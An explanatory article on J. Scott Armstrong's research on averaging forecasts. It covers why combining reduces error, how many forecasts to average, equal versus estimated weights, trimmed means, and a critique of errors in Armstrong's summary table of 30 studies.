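# J. Scott Armstrong on combining forecasts

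## How Armstrong combined forecasts, and why averaging reduces error

Combining forecasts means averaging several separate forecasts of the same quantity, using a rule that someone else could repeat. A firm that wants to predict next year's sales might ask its sales manager, extend the trend of past sales, and survey customers about their buying plans, then take the mean of the three forecasts. J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023), a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, advised forecasters to do this instead of searching for the one best method or expert.

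Armstrong trained as an engineer, finished a doctorate in management at MIT in 1968 and taught marketing at Wharton until 2020. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's obituary, *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing*, credits him with founding the *Journal of Forecasting* in 1982, and the International Institute of Forecasters, in *In memory of Professor J. Scott Armstrong*, names him as one of its founders. His advice on averaging appeared in *Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook he edited, where Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 57 studies. The literature had grown quickly since 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published methods for finding the best weights for each forecast. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, had already catalogued more than 200 works and concluded that simple averages often do reasonably well compared with complex schemes. Armstrong used Clemen's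 bibliography to find studies and e-mailed researchers to ask what he had missed. He found computer searches almost useless (one returned 115 papers, of which nine were relevant).

Armstrong's definition of combining is stricter than everyday usage because the averaging has to follow a stated rule. The forecasts being averaged, called components, may differ in their data, their method or both. In Dalrymple's 1987 survey of 134 American companies, 39% said they usually or frequently combined their sales forecasts. Armstrong suspected that they meant informal averaging, which his definition excludes.

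Several measures of error can be used to judge the combined forecast, and lower is better on all of them. The absolute error is the distance between a forecast and the true value. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the absolute errors, each expressed as a percentage of the true value. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count more heavily. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the forecast. For probability forecasts, the counterpart of the MSE is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

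Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) add two terms in *Combining Forecasts*, which applies the method to elections. The typical error is the average of the components' errors, which is the error to expect from a component picked at random. The combined error is the error of the averaged forecast. The error reduction is the gap between the two as a percentage of the typical error, so it does not measure improvement over the best component. Armstrong's best-known figure, 12.5%, is the mean error reduction across 30 comparisons of ex ante forecasts, which use only information available before the outcome.

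### Why an average has less error

The combined error can never exceed the typical error. Write e₁ to e_N for the errors of N forecasts, with a plus sign for a forecast that is too high and a minus sign for one that is too low. The error of the average is the average of these errors, so pluses and minuses cancel. The typical error drops the signs first, and nothing cancels:

|(e₁ + … + e_N) / N| ≤ (|e₁| + … + |e_N|) / N

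The two sides are equal when no errors have opposite signs. The left side is smaller when at least one forecast is too high and another is too low. Larrick and Soll (2006) introduced the term "bracketing" for this situation in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*.

Graefe and colleagues give a worked example from the 2012 American presidential election, in which Barack Obama won 52.0% of the two-party vote. Months earlier, a model by Abramowitz had predicted 50.6% and one by Klarner 51.2%. These forecasts were too low by 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points, so their typical error was 1.1 points. Their average, 50.9%, was also off by 1.1 points, so combining them was no better than picking one at random. A third model, by Erikson and Wlezien, had predicted 52.6%, which was 0.6 points too high. The typical error of this forecast and Abramowitz's was 1.0 points, but their average, 51.6%, was off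 by only 0.4 points, a 60% reduction in error.

Averaging reduces squared error whenever the forecasts differ, even if they do not bracket the outcome. This is because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts around their mean. The Abramowitz and Klarner forecasts have an average squared error of 1.30, and their mean has a squared error of 1.21. Averaging them therefore gives a small gain in MSE but none in absolute error.

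A forecaster would rather beat the better of two forecasts than a random pick between them. The average has a smaller absolute error than the better forecast exactly when the two forecasts bracket the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the errors are a and b on opposite sides, with b the larger, the average misses by (b − a)/2, which is smaller than a exactly when b is smaller than 3a. Abramowitz's error of 1.4 was less than three times Erikson and Wlezien's 0.6, so the average beat both. This reasoning doesn't apply to categorical forecasts, because two yes-or-no answers cannot bracket the truth, and Graefe and colleagues warn that combining can make such forecasts worse.

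Bracketing describes a single occasion. Over many occasions the gain depends on how closely the components' errors move together. Take N unbiased forecasts whose errors all have the same variance s², with the same correlation r between any two of them. The variance of their average contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N², and this simplifies to:

MSE = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

With s² = 100, the formula gives these values:

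| Number of forecasts | MSE if r = 0.8 | MSE if r = 0.5 | MSE if r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| 10 | 82 | 55 | 28 |
| No limit | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Averaging N forecasts reduces only the s²(1 − r) part of the MSE, shrinking it to 1/N of its size. Five forecasts therefore achieve 80% of the possible reduction in MSE, whatever r is. The possible reduction is 20% of a single forecast's MSE when r is 0.8 and 80% when r is 0.2. At a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts lower the MSE by 16%, but this lowers the RMSE only from 10 to about 9.2. A bias that all the forecasts share behaves like perfectly correlated error, so averaging cannot remove it.

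Armstrong wrote that errors would ideally be negatively related, but that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. His procedure starts from the expectation that r, the correlation between errors, will usually be high.

### Choosing forecasts that differ

The first step is to find components that rest on different data or different methods, or preferably both. Armstrong's model case is a 1980 project by Baker and colleagues on how offshore nuclear power plants would affect visits to nearby beaches. They surveyed experts, looked at beaches near nuclear plants on land, and asked local residents whether they would still visit. Using different data can be as simple as forecasting American imports of Japanese cars twice, once from the American count of imports and once from the Japanese count of exports, since the two governments' numbers disagree. Armstrong also thought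 it more objective to use separate forecasters than to have one forecaster use several methods.

The best evidence for this step comes from a panel of 22 American economists whose forecasts appear in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, measured how alike any two economists were by their self-reported theories (Keynesian, monetarist, supply-side) and techniques (judgment, econometric models, time-series analysis). Graefe and colleagues report that, for real GNP, averaging the forecasts of the 5% of pairs most similar in theory cut the error by 11%, while averaging those of the 5% most diverse cut it by 23%. When pairs were sorted by technique, the reductions were 2% for the most similar and 21% for the most diverse. If these are reductions in MSE, as in Armstrong's account of the same study,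 the formula implies correlations of about 0.96 for the pairs most similar in technique and about 0.58 for the most diverse.

Forecasts of company earnings show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Armstrong reviewed a 1990 study in which Lobo and Nair used two sets of analysts' forecasts and two statistical extrapolations for 96 firms. Averaging the two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the MAPE by 0.6%, averaging the two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and averaging one of each cut it by 5.2%.

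When Armstrong compared across studies instead of within them, however, combinations of different methods did no better than combinations of the same method. He attributed this to other differences between the studies, which is plausible because they vary in subject, horizon, error measure and number of forecasts combined. The evidence for combining different methods comes from the comparisons within studies, and it looks solid.

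### How many forecasts

Armstrong next recommends using at least five forecasts when they are inexpensive to get. He relied partly on *Averages of Forecasts*, in which Makridakis and Winkler (1983) averaged up to ten extrapolation methods on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a forecasting tournament. With each added method, accuracy improved and varied less from one combination to another. In Armstrong's reading, five methods brought most of the possible gain. At the longest horizon, 18 months, averaging two methods cut the MAPE by 10.1% and averaging five cut it by 24.2%.

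The error in averaged human judgments follows a similar curve. In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at Time, Inc. to forecast the number of advertising pages that *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Each made 42 forecasts from the same five figures, without knowing which year they belonged to. Ashton and Ashton then averaged the forecasts of every possible group of every size. The mean MAPE was 10.52% for single forecasters, 8.89% for groups of two, 7.89% for groups of four, 7.69% for groups of five, and 7.19% for all 13 together. Armstrong, who argued for combining forecasts, understated this benefit in his chapter. He put the reduction in error from using four experts at about 3.5%, but the published figures give 25%.

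Larger groups also reduced the risk of a very inaccurate forecast. The worst single forecaster had a MAPE of 20.24%, the worst group of five 12.61%, and the worst group of eight 10.40%, slightly below the average for people working alone.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, tested the figure of five on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that now has about 40 participants, using data from 1968 to 2023. They drew 30,000 random groups of each size and tracked the MSE of the group's average. Most of the gain came by the fifth forecaster, and little remained after the tenth. They then proved that this flattening follows from the arithmetic of averaging rather than from anything specific to forecasting. The MSE averaged over all groups of a given size follows the formula above exactly, for any set of forecasts whose errors average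 zero and have stable variances. The forecasters need not be equally good or equally correlated, because s² is their average variance and r is their average covariance divided by s².

The older studies support this. In Ashton and Ashton's data, groups of five achieved 85% of the improvement that all 13 achieved. The formula predicts 87%, although it applies to squared errors and they used MAPE. Armstrong reports that combining forecasts from any two of Batchelor and Dua's economists reduced the MSE by 9.2% on average. That implies a correlation of about 0.82 between their errors, from which the formula predicts a 16.6% reduction for groups of ten, compared with the reported 16.4%.

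So the studies Armstrong cited for "at least five" could not have supported a very different number. Other researchers chose different numbers based on much the same curve. Hogarth recommended six to 20 experts. Libby and Blashfield found that most of the improvement came with the first three, and recommended five to nine. Three forecasts yield two-thirds of the attainable gain, six yield 83% and 20 yield 95%, so five is a sensible default, though where to stop depends on what another forecast costs.

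How much averaging reduces error depends on what is being forecast. Diebold and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, an average of five forecasters had 84% of a single forecaster's MSE for growth and 66% for inflation. Going from five to 15 forecasters lowered those figures only to about 82% and 61%. Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference between growth and inflation to economists' disagreement about how to model inflation. For Armstrong's procedure, these results mean that the first step matters more than the second. If all forecasts are equally accurate, averaging two with a correlation of 0.2 gives a lower MSE than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.8, so someone with four similar models gains more from adding one different source than from adding a fifth similar model.

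The Time, Inc. figures show that a single group of five can still do much better or worse than the average group of five, which is a reason to combine more than five forecasts when the extra ones are free.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the forecasts

Armstrong wanted the component forecasts averaged mechanically, by a written rule. He recommended starting with equal weights and dropping the highest and lowest forecasts if there are five or more. He distrusted averaging by judgment because it lets people bias the result toward what they want. In one survey of sales forecasting that he cites, 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low and 14.6% too high.

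Experiments support him. Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1986), in *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, used 68 monthly series from the M-competition. By Armstrong's account, 35 people extended the series by 18 months, from tables and from graphs, and then combined the two sets of forecasts by judgment. This took longer than combining them mechanically and was less accurate. In 1974 Rowse, Gustafson and Ludke asked 96 experienced firemen, in groups of four, how likely different kinds of fire were. Each group discussed its answer and reached agreement. The researchers also combined the members' estimates using five formulas, one with equal weights and the others with weights based on the firemen's ratings of themselves or each other. All five formulas were more accurate than the agreed answer.

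Weinberg's study of ticket sales is perhaps the most telling. Managers of 15 performing-arts events predicted attendance after seeing an econometric model's forecast. The model alone had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 31.2%, while the managers, using the model and their own judgment, had 34.8%. A plain average of the two had 28.9%. The managers had information that the model lacked, but they gave it too much weight.

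Fischer and Harvey found in 1999 that people who weighted forecasts by judgment beat equal weights when they had good feedback on each source's accuracy, but not when the feedback was poor.

Graefe and colleagues also advise forecasters to specify the rule for combining forecasts before they analyse the data, since otherwise they can bias the result towards what they want, possibly without noticing. Armstrong thought this most important on emotional subjects such as gun laws, where people tend to put all the weight on the forecast that agrees with them. He then cited with evident approval John Lott's forecast that laws making it easier to carry concealed handguns would reduce murders, noting that Lott's several econometric models agreed. By Armstrong's own standards that agreement is weak support, because the models came from one analyst and their errors could easily have been correlated.

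### When to combine, and when not to

Armstrong named three situations that favour combining. The first is uncertainty about which method is best. A good fit to past data was a poor guide to which model to trust when Meade and Islam tried seven methods of technological forecasting on 47 data sets. The combined forecast was more accurate than the best-fitting model in 77% of the ex ante forecasts.

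The second is uncertainty about the situation, as with long horizons or volatile series. Here Armstrong's evidence is weaker than he made it sound. He often compared gains in percentage points, which grow almost automatically when the errors are large. The last column below converts the figures from his chapter to proportional reductions in error so that they can be compared.

| Study | Situation | Typical MAPE | Combined MAPE | Error reduction |
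| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makridakis and Winkler | 9 months ahead | 19.7% | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| | 18 months ahead | 45.5% | 40.9% | 10.1% |
| Schnaars | 1 year ahead | 11.5% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| | 5 years ahead | 45.8% | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| Lobo | 1 quarter ahead | 14.8% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| | 4 quarters ahead | 36.8% | 32.3% | 12.2% |
| Lobo | Analysts agree most | 14.7% | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| | Analysts agree least | 66.0% | 57.6% | 12.7% |

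Only Makridakis and Winkler's series show a clearly larger percentage reduction in error from combining when forecasting is harder. In Lobo's earnings data, the reduction is slightly smaller in the harder case. Armstrong reported a contrary result from Sanders and Ritzman, whose warehouse data showed error reductions of 10.4% for the more variable series and 20.6% for the steadier ones. Still, the same percentage reduction removes more error when the errors are large.

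The third situation is one where a large error would be disastrous, and Armstrong mentions bankruptcy, death and war. The advice to combine here needs no data, because an average cannot be further from the truth than its worst component. Combining therefore avoids the risk of choosing the worst forecast.

He also saw two cases against simple averaging. If a forecaster knows in advance which method is best, that method should get more weight, perhaps all of it. Graefe and colleagues limit this exception to situations with strong prior evidence for one method and very little chance of bracketing, because even a forecast known to be the best can lose to an average under the three-times condition. The other case concerns incentives. Someone bidding for a contract may need the single best forecast and be willing to risk a bad one. An economist who wants attention may do well to predict something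 extreme, since people remember bold forecasts that came true and tend to ignore those that failed. Batchelor and Dua reported evidence in 1992 that economic forecasters behave this way, and Armstrong advised forecasters with that aim not to combine.

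## When to weight forecasts equally

Armstrong advised starting with equal weights "unless you have strong evidence to support unequal weighting". He would give more weight to a method that had been more accurate in tests on the same kind of problem. For companies' annual earnings, for example, he would weight analysts' judgment more heavily than statistical extrapolations, because it had done better across 14 studies. Knowledge of the situation ("domain knowledge") can also justify unequal weights, mainly by identifying methods that are unlikely to work. He suggested asking about five experts to set weights independently, and not using their weights if they disagreed. He knew of no study that had tested this.

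Armstrong did not fully trust calculated weights, even when they were based on a good track record. The textbook method weights each forecast by the inverse of its MSE, but he suspected that MSEs were too unstable for this and preferred the RMSE. With either measure, he would move the calculated weights closer to equal weights, "perhaps by using the average of the two weights". Calculated weights of 80% and 20% would then become 65% and 35%.

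### What unequal weights can gain

Take two unbiased forecasts with RMSEs of s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r between their errors. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 that the combined forecast has the lowest MSE when the weight on the first forecast is

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

and the second forecast gets the rest. With r = 0.5, the formula gives these results for two pairs of forecasts:

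| | RMSEs of 9 and 11 | RMSEs of 8 and 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal weight on the better forecast | 69% | 86% |
| RMSE of the better forecast alone | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| RMSE with equal weights | 8.67 | 8.72 |
| RMSE with optimal weights | 8.45 | 7.86 |
| RMSE with weights halfway between | 8.51 | 8.08 |

In the first pair, the optimal weights are far from equal but hardly improve the forecast. In the second, equal weights are less accurate than the better forecast alone, and weights halfway between equal and optimal recover most of the lost accuracy. At this correlation, equal weights are more accurate than the better forecast only if the other forecast's RMSE is less than 30% larger. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 11%.

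These figures assume that the forecaster knows both RMSEs and the correlation. In practice they must be estimated from past errors, and the formula is sensitive to them. If r is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the optimal weight on the better forecast rises from 69% to 96% in the first pair and from 86% to 124% in the second, where the worse forecast gets a weight of −24%. Clemen reported that two large comparisons, one by Newbold and Granger and one by Winkler and Makridakis, favoured ignoring correlations when setting weights. With r set to zero, the formula gives inverse-MSE weights, which put 60% and 69% on the better forecast in the two pairs, almost the same as halfway shrinkage does.

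According to *On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating weights for m forecasts from T past occasions raises the expected MSE by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, and by more if the pattern of errors changes over time. In the first pair, equal weights have an MSE 5.4% above the optimum, so estimated weights need about 18 past occasions to do as well. With ten occasions, their RMSE would be about 8.86, compared with 8.67 for equal weights. In the second pair, equal weights have an MSE 23% above the optimum, so about five occasions are enough.

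Armstrong offered halfway shrinkage as a guess, but there is a good argument for it. Compared with the optimal weights, estimated weights add E to the expected MSE and equal weights add L. This loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimal weights. Going halfway halves both the estimation error and the distance that equal weights would leave, so if the estimates are right on average, the expected loss is (E + L)/4. This is less than both E and L unless one is at least three times the other. In the first pair with ten past occasions, E is 7.1 and L is 3.9, and the halfway weights have an RMSE of about 8.61, lower than either alternative. The best amount of shrinkage is E/(E + L), so weights should be shrunk more when data are scarce or the forecasts are about equally good.

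### Armstrong's evidence

Armstrong took much of his case for equal weights from Clemen's review. He noted that the studies in it did not use domain knowledge, and that researchers usually had little reason to prefer any of the methods in advance. He also cited evidence that past accuracy is often a poor guide to future accuracy. In 1967 Winkler found that weighting students' forecasts of football games by their earlier accuracy, or by how expert they thought they were, did no better than weighting them equally. Armstrong pointed out that the students were not experts and had poor feedback. MacLaughlin ranked 12 American econometric services by accuracy and found that the rankings for 1971 were negatively related to those for 1972. Pencavel found that the most accurate of five models of the British economy in one year did not tend to be the most accurate the next.

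Other studies in the chapter favour unequal weights. Lobo (1991) tested four ways of weighting forecasts of company earnings by past accuracy. All four beat equal weights in a later test period, with an average MAPE of 52.8% against 56%. Shamseldin, O'Connor and Liang (1997) forecast river runoff in 11 regions. Equal weights reduced the typical MAPE by 9.4%, and two schemes based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6% on average. In both studies, the error was about 5.7% lower with accuracy-based weights than with equal weights. Krishnamurti and colleagues also found that regression-based weights beat equal weights in forecasts of wind and rain one to three days ahead.

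The two sets of results are compatible. Forecasters of earnings and weather make many similar forecasts and soon learn the outcomes, whereas those who make annual forecasts of the economy learn one outcome a year. This also fits Fischer and Harvey's experiment, in which people's own weights beat equal weights only when they had good feedback. The runoff result is the least secure because it rests on only 22 test forecasts.

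### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often do better in practice than estimated weights. Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle", a term that goes back to Stock and Watson in 2004, because with enough data estimated weights should do at least as well, since the estimation can arrive at equal weights if they are best. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues reviewed five decades of research and concluded that simple schemes are hard to beat. They cite Genre and colleagues, who in 2013 tried many ways of combining forecasts of economic growth and unemployment in the euro area and found few that outperformed the simple average. In the M4 competition, a later forecasting tournament, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series.

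The usual explanation for why equal weights do well, set out by Smith and Wallis in 2009, is that estimating the optimal weights introduces error. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, pointed out that this error can outweigh the gain from optimal weights only if the possible gain is small. If the forecasts are equally accurate, no two errors are negatively correlated and no weight is negative, Elliott found that equal weights raise the mean squared error by at most 11% above the optimum with three forecasts and 25% with four. The 11% requires two forecasts with uncorrelated errors and a third that adds nothing to them. If the errors of those two have a correlation of 0.4 instead, the increase is below 5%.

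These conditions are realistic for economists' forecasts. Elliott and Liao found that every pair of real GDP forecasters they examined in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters had similar error variances and positively correlated errors. They then generated random correlation patterns that met the conditions, and in the vast majority equal weights raised MSE by less than 5% compared with optimal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past occasions (25 years of quarterly data), having to estimate the weights raises MSE by about 6%, which is more than optimal weights could save in nearly all of these patterns.

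Elliott also used the survey to compare equal and estimated weights directly. For 9,015 groups of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common, Elliott estimated weights on the first two-thirds of each record and tested them on the rest. Equal weights were more accurate in 64% of the groups. When Elliott and Liao later required more than 40 quarters in common, equal weights were more accurate in only about half of 6,648 groups. Errors in estimating the weights would produce this pattern, although the two samples also cover different years.

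Equal weights can be optimal even when the forecasts are not equally accurate. Elliott showed that they are optimal exactly when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with the others is the same for every forecast. Suppose that two forecasts have MSEs of 100 and an error covariance of 60, while a third has an MSE of 120 but an error covariance of only 40 with each of them. The sum is 200 for all three, so the third forecast should get a third of the weight despite its higher MSE, because its errors covary less with the others'.

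The same condition shows when equal weights do badly. Elliott and Liao found that they do worst when a set contains many near-duplicates, and that the best response is to drop some forecasts and average the rest. For example, a set might contain four identical forecasts and a fifth from a different source, each with an MSE of 100, and a correlation of 0.5 between the fifth and the others. A simple average has an MSE of 84. Counting the four duplicates as one forecast lowers it to 75. PollyVote, an election forecast that Armstrong helped to create, avoids much of this problem by averaging within each method first and then weighting the methods equally.

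Elliott also tried using past data to choose the subset of forecasters with the most accurate simple average. In the three-forecaster groups, this was the worst of three approaches only 12% of the time, compared with 29% for averaging everyone and 59% for estimated weights. But it was the best less often than averaging everyone (27% against 45%), so its main advantage is avoiding bad results.

### Recent attempts to beat the average

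Several papers from 2026 report beating the simple average, mostly by staying close to it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Exploiting Heterogeneity in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, adjusted the survey average using individual forecasters' deviations from it. Among their methods, ridge regression shrinks all the adjustments toward zero, and so shrinks the weights toward equality, while the adaptive lasso keeps a few adjustments and drops the rest. They forecast one quarter ahead for the United States and four quarters ahead for the euro area. The table gives each method's MSE as a multiple of the simple average's, so a figure below 1 means the method beat the average.

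| Forecast | Test period | Ridge | Adaptive lasso | Regression without shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US inflation | 2010–2019 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 27.7 |
| | 2015–2025 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| US unemployment | 2010–2019 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 4.9 |
| | 2015–2025 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 20.8 |
| Euro-area inflation | 2010–2019 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 8.6 |
| | 2015–2025 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 17.7 |
| Euro-area growth | 2010–2019 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 12.8 |
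| | 2015–2025 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 834.7 |
| Euro-area unemployment | 2010–2019 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 12.1 |
| | 2015–2025 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 28.3 |

The last column is an extreme case of the puzzle, since there were many forecasters and few quarters from which to estimate their weights. The methods with shrinkage did better on the American data, where Lee and Lee had at least 114 quarters for estimation, than on the European data, where they had 41 or 63. But the better method for the United States changed from one period to the next, and a forecaster would have had to choose in advance. Each test also covers only 40 quarters, so some sizeable gains, such as the lasso's 26% on American unemployment, are not statistically significant.

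Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, used a method very close to Armstrong's proposal to predict how much American shares would return above Treasury bills. They estimated optimal weights on one stretch of data and used the next stretch to decide how far to shrink them toward equality. For one-month forecasts from 2007 to 2019, the method's MSE was up to 5.4% lower than that of forecasting the historical average return. Equal weights and optimal weights each did worse than the historical average. In the set-up they examined most closely, the method went more than 90% of the way to equal weights in about two-thirds of the one-month forecasts, so halfway would usually have been too little. By the formula above, going that far is right when estimation error adds at least nine times as much to the MSE as equal weighting does. At horizons of one and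 two years, some versions of the estimated weights did better than the shrunken ones, and the overall gains were weaker when the data ran to 2024.

The largest margins come from Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*. They forecast American GDP growth over 48 quarters with sets of 1,000 neural networks with randomly drawn internal connections. Their follow-the-leader scheme puts all the weight on whichever model has the smallest total error so far. For one type of network, the scheme's MSE was 20% below the simple average's when the networks differed only in their random connections, and 44% below when their settings varied too. Follow-the-leader was less accurate than the average in two of 16 comparisons, while AdaHedge, which shifts weight more gradually, was more accurate in all 16.

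The simple average was a weak benchmark here, however. In the most varied sets, about a fifth of the networks had a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the average was less accurate than a standard model that used only the previous quarter's growth. Armstrong's advice assumes that every component has some validity, and he would hardly have given equal weight to hundreds of models that failed this test. Ballarin and colleagues' results are good evidence for removing poor models before averaging, but they provide little evidence on how to weight a few reasonable ones.

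### Rule-based forecasting

Armstrong proposed rule-based forecasting as an alternative to both equal and estimated weights. In a 1989 comment, *The End of the Beginning or the Beginning of the End?*, he described the gains from combining as "consistent but modest" and complained that research had not established how to combine methods in each situation. Rule-based forecasting, which he and Fred Collopy developed in a 1992 paper, sets the weights on several extrapolation methods according to features of the series. For instance, a rule might give more weight to a method that extends the trend if sales have risen steadily and managers expect the growth to continue, or to a forecast of no change if they expect a sudden break.

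The rules come from earlier research and knowledge of the situation, so the forecaster does not have to estimate new weights from each short series. This avoids much of the estimation error behind the puzzle, provided that the rules hold for new series. In his 2001 chapter, Armstrong reports one application in which unequal weights improved accuracy even though the domain knowledge came from only two experts, who knew little about the series.

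### Trimming the extremes

Armstrong advised dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, which gives a trimmed mean, because an extreme forecast may come from a miscalculation, bad data or a misunderstanding. He called this advice speculative because forecasters had not studied trimming. His indirect evidence was thin and came from medians, the most heavily trimmed means possible. In Agnew's study of 16 economists, the median's mean absolute error was about 4.8% lower than the mean's. McNees found little difference between the two, with the mean more accurate by RMSE and the median more accurate by absolute error. In a marketing simulation by Larréché and Moinpour, the median was closer to the truth in 56% of 96 forecasts, which could easily be due to chance.

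Jose and Winkler tested trimming in 2008. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, trimmed means performed robustly and were most attractive when the individual forecasts varied a lot. So did winsorised means, which replace the extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones instead of dropping them. This supports Armstrong's advice, but heavier trimming is not always better. In Ballarin and colleagues' GDP forecasts, the median, which drops all but the middle one or two forecasts, was less accurate than the simple average in all 16 comparisons.

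Suppose that five forecasts are 40, 45, 47, 50 and 80. Their mean is 52.4, and dropping the highest and lowest gives a trimmed mean of 47.3. If the actual value is 48, trimming cuts the error from 4.4 to 0.7. If it is 70, trimming raises the error from 17.6 to 22.7 because it drops the 80, which was the closest forecast. The trimmed mean is more accurate whenever the actual value is below about 49.9. Looking into the 80 before deciding whether to drop it would let in the kind of judgment that Armstrong wanted a written rule to keep out.

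## How large the error reductions are

Armstrong's 12.5% error reduction is an unweighted average of 30 percentages. To qualify, a study had to report ex ante forecasts, allow a comparison between an equally weighted average of forecasts and the typical forecast in it, and test at least five forecasts against outcomes. When a study tried several combinations, Armstrong used the one that best followed his advice, so a study that averaged two, three and four forecasts contributed only the average of four. When forecasts covered several horizons, he averaged across them. He contacted researchers from 22 studies to check his summaries, and the 16 replies led him to correct two.

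The reductions range from 3.4% to 24.2%, with a median of 11.9%. These five rows include both extremes:

| Study | Forecasts combined | Subject | Error measure | Error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen and Winkler (1986) | 4 econometric models | US GNP | Mean absolute error | 3.4% |
| Thorndike (1938) | 4 to 6 people | Knowledge questions | Share wrong | 6.6% |
| Kaplan and colleagues (1950) | 26 judges | Social and scientific events | Share wrong | 13.0% |
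| Batchelor and Dua (1995) | 10 economists | US economy | MSE | 16.4% |
| Makridakis and Winkler (1983) | 5 extrapolation methods | Monthly economic series | MAPE | 24.2% |

Each row counts equally, however much data it contains. Levine's study of business investment has six forecasts, while Lobo's study of company earnings has 6,560. Landefeld and Seskin's study of spending on plant and equipment supplies three of the 30 rows, and three other studies supply two each. Averaging each study's rows first, so that every study counts once, gives an average error reduction of 12.0%.

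The full table also shows no sign that larger combinations do better. The mean error reduction is 12.8% for the rows with two components and 14.7% for those with at least five, but only 9.7% for the rows in between. The studies differ in too many other ways for the effect of the number of forecasts to be visible.

### Mistakes in the table

The entry for Kaplan and colleagues is wrong because it gives the drop in percentage points instead of the percentage reduction in error. Their judges were wrong 47% of the time on average and their combined forecasts 34% of the time, which is a drop of 13 percentage points but a 28% reduction in error. Armstrong calculated Thorndike's entry as a percentage reduction. The typical person was wrong on 38.1% of questions and the groups on 35.6%, a reduction of 6.6%. Correcting Kaplan's entry to 28% raises the overall average only to about 13%.

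Armstrong's table has other slips. It gives a 7.0% error reduction for Okun's study of housing starts, but his text gives a typical error of 8.0% and a combined error of 6.5%, which is a 19% reduction. The row on camera sales comes from Armstrong's own "backcasts" of past years, although the table is supposed to contain only ex ante forecasts. The largest entry, Makridakis and Winkler's 24.2%, breaks his rule about horizons because it comes only from forecasts 18 months ahead. Combining helped their nine-month forecasts much less.

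Mixing error measures also distorts the average. Batchelor and Dua's 16.4% reduction in MSE is only about 8.6% in RMSE. Winkler and Poses's study of hospital patients used the Brier score, and the same conversion lowers its 12.2% reduction to about 6.3%.

Armstrong's arithmetic was careless in places, but these problems largely cancel out, so his average is still about right. Correcting Kaplan's and Okun's entries, converting the two squared-error rows and dropping the backcasts gives an average of 13.2%. Also halving Makridakis and Winkler's entry, as a rough allowance for the shorter horizons, gives 12.8%.

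### Why there were always gains

Armstrong wrote that although the gains varied, "there were always gains". This result was guaranteed for nearly every row in his table, because the combined forecast's error can never exceed the typical error. In *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism* (2009), the economist Charles Manski explained the general reason using Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line drawn between two of their points. If the penalty for a forecast's error is convex, the penalty for the average forecast is never more than the average penalty for the individual forecasts. Absolute and squared errors are both convex.

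Manski was responding to Clemen's review, which called the evidence that combining improves accuracy "virtually unanimous", but the criticism applies equally to Armstrong. Manski traced the idea behind it in statistics to a 1950 paper by Hodges and Lehmann, and noted that McNees had complained in 1992 that forecasters ignored it. Armstrong cited McNees's article in his chapter, but only for its comparison of means and medians. He also stated the inequality himself, as a reason to combine when large errors would be damaging, yet he still presented the unbroken run of gains as a finding.

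Only the size of the gains is informative. By the formula for averaging equally accurate forecasts, combining five forecasts would reduce RMSE by 12.5% if their errors had a correlation of about 0.7. The inequality also limits how much publication bias could have affected Armstrong's table. There can be no unpublished studies in which the average had a larger absolute error than its typical component, but there could be many in which the gain was too small for a journal to publish.

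Combining does not always reduce error when forecasts are either right or wrong. If three of five people answer a yes-or-no question wrong, their typical error rate is 60%, but the majority's is 100%. If each person is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Thorndike's and Kaplan's studies were therefore the two in the table that could most clearly have shown a loss, so their gains are meaningful evidence for combining.

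### Harder comparisons

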